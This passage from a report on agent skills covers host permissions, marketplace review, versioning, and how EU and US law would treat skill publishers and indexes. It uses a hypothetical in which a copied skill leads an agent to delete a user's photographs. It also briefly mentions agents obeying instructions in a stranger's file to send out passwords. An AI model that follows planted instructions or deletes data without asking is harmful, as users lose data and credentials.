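This has to happen in each product separately. *Build once, run on any agent* (Griffiths, 2026) states that skills are reusable files but tools and permissions remain specific to the host. A skill that is safe in one agent may therefore be able to do much more in another. The foundation's new projects include OpenSandbox, a system from Alibaba for running agents and their code in isolation. It could make such limits easier to build, but each vendor decides whether to use it.

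Someone also has to choose the limits. If they are too strict, the skill stops working, and if the host asks about every action, people start approving without reading. The host can't copy the limits from the skill's `allowed-tools` field, because that field only lists tools the agent may use without asking and doesn't restrict anything. Pandey and colleagues also found that most such declarations on ClawHub were incomplete.

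### The case for a simple format

The maintainers of Agent Skills set a high bar for new features because every agent developer has to understand and support each one. They write in their guide, "When in doubt, leave it out," and ask for proposals that solve a problem someone has had. Vercel makes a similar argument for Agent Plugins, which it calls "small on purpose" so that agents can keep experimenting.

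The format's rapid spread supports the case for keeping its rules loose. More than 70 products adopted it within ten months of Anthropic publishing the standard. Stricter rules would also exclude many existing skills. If version numbers became compulsory, about 80% of the skills in Jia and colleagues' study would fail.

But much of the missing information wouldn't require any work from authors. GitHub's installer already writes a skill's source into the front matter. A standard field for the source would be a small addition and would solve a problem people have clearly had.

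### Package managers or app stores

Jia et al. and Trent want people to manage skills like software packages, with versions, owners and reviewed changes. The George Washington University essay makes the same case from experience with research software, where good habits took about three decades to develop. It argues that setting conventions now will be easier than adding them to millions of files later.

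The essay gives the example of a skill for research budgets that contains a university's current rates. When the rates expire, the skill keeps producing tidy spreadsheets with the wrong figures. A named maintainer and a date for the next review might prevent this, but a version number wouldn't.

npm's records didn't stop the 2025 worm, but they let organisations find out afterwards whether they had installed an infected version. Package discipline is therefore better at limiting damage and distributing fixes than at keeping bad entries out.

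For quality, the essay puts more weight on curation, because people who install a skill usually know less about the subject than the skill's author does. The writer and a group of students read skills from public engineering repositories and found that many were well organised but had apparently never been tested on a real problem. This informal sample fits the middling quality scores in *SkillsBench*. Curated skills helped agents considerably in that benchmark, but its organisers chose them to suit particular tasks, so a general store would be unlikely to do as well.

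Only some marketplaces could review skills the way app stores review apps. Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day, but it takes a commission on sales. ClawHub gained about 205 listings a day in early summer. At ten minutes per review, that would be 34 hours of work a day, or four to five full-time reviewers. New versions and rejected uploads would add to this, but the work would still be feasible. SkillsMP has more than four million listings collected from GitHub, so it would have to review a small selection and mark the rest as unchecked.

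### Relying on the host

Kirschner, a core maintainer of Agent Plugins, argues that no single organisation or specification should try to solve every problem. He treats finding a plugin as separate from trusting it, and says the agent's developer should handle approval, isolation and other limits on what a plugin may do. These limits protect users from skills that no scanner has flagged, including ones that change after review.

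Wang and colleagues' tests support part of this view, since the choice of model made more difference than the installed skills when the request for a risky download was explicit. But host limits don't prevent errors caused by a skill that gives bad advice within its permissions, such as wrong accounts from an agent that treats credit notes as bills. These limits also don't help anyone choose between five similar skills.

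### Skills as a passing stage

OSS Insight's *Agent Skills Are Not the Endgame*, an analysis of GitHub activity from March 2026, describes skills as a temporary layer. It predicts that agents will learn many of today's instructions, keep lasting memories and use tools directly, so that people no longer have to remind them to check a security guideline. The more complex skills would become more like conventional software, with versions and tests.

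The analysis also questions how well skills will last in the meantime. A text editor's settings file usually keeps working after an update, but an agent may follow the same SKILL.md differently after a model change, so pinning the file doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. This is a serious objection to relying on package discipline alone, and a reason to retest important skills when the model changes.

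Some of the evidence for the wider claim is weaker. The writer cites 638 open issues for ClawHub and 360 for Vercel's installer as signs that people want things the format can't express, but doesn't sort them by subject, and popular projects attract many ordinary bug reports. The writer also expected fragmentation for everything beyond simple instruction files. Since then, SKILL.md has become a widely shared format, although hooks and other parts of plugins still differ between agents.

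Odell's trial of general engineering advice fits the idea that models will absorb many skills. *SkillsBench* fits it less well, because curated skills still helped the newer models. Skills that contain local knowledge should stay useful longest. A better model may no longer need instructions for reading invoices, but it will still need a written note of who approves them at a particular company, or access to the records.

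## By December 2026: what the law asks of those who publish and list skills

The main European and American laws on platforms, product security, liability and copyright predate agent skills. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of them to a skill marketplace by 5 December 2026. How each law applies must therefore be inferred from its text, official guidance and cases about other products.

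Suppose Maya publishes `invoice-check` in her public GitHub repository, free and without a licence. Ben copies it into his own repository and adds a line telling the agent to delete duplicate files. An index finds Ben's version and lists it. Nadia, who lives in Belgium, installs it to check her builder's bills, and her agent deletes a folder of family photographs. All three are private individuals, and nobody meant any harm.

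### Whether a marketplace is a host

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a hosting service as one that stores information its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public. ClawHub seems to fit both definitions, because authors upload skills and anyone can download them. GitHub, which stores Ben's copy, seems to fit both too.

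The index is a harder case. Ben never asked it to list anything, so it probably isn't hosting for him. It would then have no duty as a host to handle complaints about his skill, but would also lack a host's protection from liability. However, an index that lets authors claim, edit or withdraw their listings could count as a host, because it stores information on their behalf.

That protection is fairly broad. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials*, a host isn't liable for a user's illegal content unless it actually knows about the content and fails to remove it promptly. Hosts have no general duty to look for such content, and they keep their protection if they choose to look. ClawHub can therefore scan skills without taking on liability for everything it misses. A clear finding of malware might count as knowledge, but one scanner's mild warning probably wouldn't.

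In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice repeated its earlier case law on when a host loses its protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*. In one of those cases, against eBay, the court had held that a marketplace isn't neutral if it helps sellers promote their offers. By that standard, a list of featured skills is riskier for a marketplace than a plain ranking by installs.

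### Complaints, reasons and traders' names

Every host, however small, must let people report illegal content electronically and must decide on their reports. If it removes or demotes something, it generally has to tell the uploader why, and whether software made the decision. This duty does not apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so ClawHub might be exempt when it deletes hundreds of packages from one account.

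Maya can therefore report Ben's copy to GitHub as a breach of her copyright. Nadia has a weaker case for removal because a careless instruction isn't necessarily illegal. GitHub could leave the instruction up unless its own rules forbid it.

Online platforms have further duties, such as running an internal complaints procedure. Article 19 exempts small firms from almost all of these, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A small firm has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million a year, according to *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC). So if an index run by one person counts as a host at all, it would have to give Ben a reason for removing his skill, but it would not have to let him appeal.

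Larger platforms on which consumers make contracts with traders must also collect each trader's name, address and proof of identity. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #9* (2025) notes that not all online shops fall into this group. A marketplace for free skills by hobbyists probably doesn't, since Ben isn't a trader and Nadia bought nothing. If Ben were a company, Nadia could argue that she made a contract by accepting the licence terms, even though she paid nothing. A platform covered by this rule would have to collect much more than the GitHub account that ClawHub requires.

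### Whether a skill is a product with digital elements

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act defines software as consisting of computer code. Maya's Python script clearly fits that definition, but Ben's instruction to delete duplicates may not, because it is an English sentence.

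In March 2026 the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), which the Commission has since replaced, described source code as instructions in a programming language. On that basis, a skill made up only of prose isn't software. The best argument against this is that an agent turns the prose into commands and runs them. If prose never counts, an author could avoid the Act by replacing a script with a written description of what it does. The wording of the definition favours excluding prose-only skills, but a folder that includes a script probably counts as software.

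Even so, neither Maya nor Ben would have duties under the Act, because it covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the final guidance of 27 July 2026, explains that free software can still be commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. Merely offering paid training or support separately doesn't make it commercial.

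The March draft gave the example of a free VPN app through which users can buy access to extra servers. A free web-search skill that works with its publisher's paid search service would be in much the same position. The publisher could argue that it sells the service and gives away only the instructions for using it. That argument is more convincing if the skill contains no code.

The Act counts software as free and open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, so publishing a skill in a public repository isn't enough. Few authors state a licence in a skill's front matter. This makes little difference to hobbyists under the Act, but a company that publishes skills without a suitable licence can't use the special rules for open-source software.

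The index probably has no duties under the Act either. Hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't by itself make the operator a distributor. Distributors must check for the EU's CE safety mark and withhold products they believe to be unsafe. Running an index for profit, through advertising or subscriptions, can't be enough on its own to make the operator a distributor, because the Act's preamble refers specifically to package managers, and some of those belong to companies.

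### Reporting duties and open-source stewards

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event: attackers exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and severe security incidents. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
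- a complete report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The duty covers products already on the market, as well as third-party components in a manufacturer's product. A company that included `invoice-check` in a paid agent would therefore have to report a flaw in the skill if attackers exploited it through that agent.

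Nobody has to report what happened to Nadia's photographs as an exploited vulnerability, because Ben made a mistake and no attacker was involved. It is less clear whether the company that makes the agent would have to report an attack that used a deliberately malicious skill. The company could argue that the agent worked as designed and that the user installed something harmful. But the Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", and an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's file to send out passwords arguably has one.

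The Act also has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that provide lasting support for particular free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. Under Article 24, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. In the March draft, its reporting duties depended on the kind of help it gave. An organisation that only managed a project's brand had none, one that ran its servers had to report severe incidents, and one that supplied engineers also had to report exploited vulnerabilities. These duties seem to start in December 2027 with the rest of Article 24.

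A company that maintains a free library of skills for other firms' products could well be a steward. ClawHub probably isn't one for Ben's skill, even if he uploads it there, because it doesn't maintain other people's skills. The Act's preamble does count hosting source code as a form of sustained support, but a steward must also keep the particular product viable, and it is hard to say that a registry does this for tens of thousands of strangers' skills.

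### Who pays for the photographs

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Following a correction in May 2026, it covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and people can claim for the loss of private data. The loss of Nadia's photographs would qualify if the product reached the market after that date. A company whose accounts the agent deleted couldn't claim, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

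Nadia's claim against Ben would probably fail anyway. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Ben's copy may not qualify for that exclusion because it has no licence. In that case, he could still avoid liability, but he would have to prove in court that he never supplied the copy commercially.

The skill may not be a product. According to the directive's preamble, in a copy published by Lexaris, information isn't a product, and the rules don't cover e-books or "the mere source code of software". In its March draft, the European Commission took this to exclude computer code itself. A skill written in prose looks even more like an e-book. But the same passage treats software as a product however people receive it, and Nadia installed the skill for her agent to carry out, not so that she could read it. The word "mere" could refer to code that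 nobody supplied for use.

Nadia might do better to claim against the company that sells the agent, which is commercial software. A court could find the agent defective if it deleted photographs during an invoice check without asking. The court would have to consider other products that people can be expected to use with the agent, which should include skills. Ben's mistake wouldn't reduce the company's liability to her, but her own fault could, for instance if she had turned off the agent's permission prompts. The company would argue that its agent followed instructions she had chosen to install, and that no one is entitled to expect protection from instructions they chose.

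The index is unlikely to have to pay compensation. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the directive's rule for online marketplaces as applying only in "very limited circumstances". The rule covers platforms on which consumers make contracts with traders, and a platform is liable only if it appears to be supplying the product itself and can't identify a responsible business within a month.

Directories often add disclaimers. Under the terms of agentskill.sh, a skill directory, users install skills at their own risk. If the directive makes a business liable, such a term can't limit an injured person's claim.

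### Claims against platforms in the United States

If Nadia lived in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would be the main obstacle to suing GitHub or the index. That law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and in this case Ben wrote the harmful line.

The closest case is probably *Diep v. Apple* (2024), about an App Store app that stole cryptocurrency. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Apple's decision to distribute the app, but not claims over Apple's own statements about the store's safety. The claims over those statements still failed because they lacked detail.

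Nadia's best counterargument would be that the index recommended the skill. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. But TikTok had chosen the video for that user, whereas an index that ranks skills by installs shows everyone the same list.

Section 230 wouldn't protect Ben, because he wrote the line himself. Nadia could sue him for negligence, but a claim that his skill was a defective product would raise the same question as in Europe, whether the skill counts as text or software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software might be.

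The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A marketplace that advertised safety scans it never ran would be a clear case. A "verified" badge would be a less clear one, because the marketplace could say it had verified only the publisher's identity, while the commission could argue that ordinary users take the badge to mean the skill is safe.

### Getting a copied skill removed

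The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives Maya a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. She sends GitHub a notice that identifies her skill and Ben's copy, and GitHub must remove the copy promptly to keep its protection from copyright claims. If Ben objects, GitHub restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless Maya sues. If `invoice-check` is an American work, she must register her copyright before suing.

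This law fits an index better than the European law does, because it has a separate provision for directories that link to infringing material. Maya can therefore send a notice to the index's operator too. If the index also keeps its own copy of the file, that provision may not protect the operator.

Copyright protects Maya's wording and code but not the procedure, so Ben could lawfully write a new skill that checks invoices the same way. He could also argue that copyright doesn't protect her text because it is too functional or because a model wrote it.

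### The gaps that remain

| Gap | Nearest rule | Why it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superseded variants | EU manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years | It doesn't cover free skills outside commerce, and a better version doesn't by itself make an older one defective |
| Missing lineage | US law forbids removing an author's name to conceal infringement | It protects credit and doesn't require a record of each copy's source |
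| Undeclared dependencies | EU manufacturers will have to list their software's components | Hobbyists have no such duty |
| No warning after installation | Larger EU marketplaces must inform consumers who bought an illegal product | Nadia didn't buy anything, and the skill may be legal |
| Near-duplicate listings | Copyright law, if somebody copied without permission | Authorised copies and independent rewrites are lawful |

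Missing lineage can also affect who is liable. If Ben sold his version, the Product Liability Directive could hold him liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts he hadn't changed. Without Maya's original to compare it with, he would struggle to prove which parts those were.

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues for legal duties because skills can act with a user's access and permissions. Such duties could fill some of these gaps, but a rule designed for ClawHub would heavily burden someone running an index alone.

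The Cyber Resilience Act may help a little from December 2027, when companies that build free components into commercial products will have to check them for vulnerabilities. A company that finds a flaw in `invoice-check` will have to tell Maya and, where appropriate, give her the fix. But it won't have to tell Ben, whose copy may have the same flaw.
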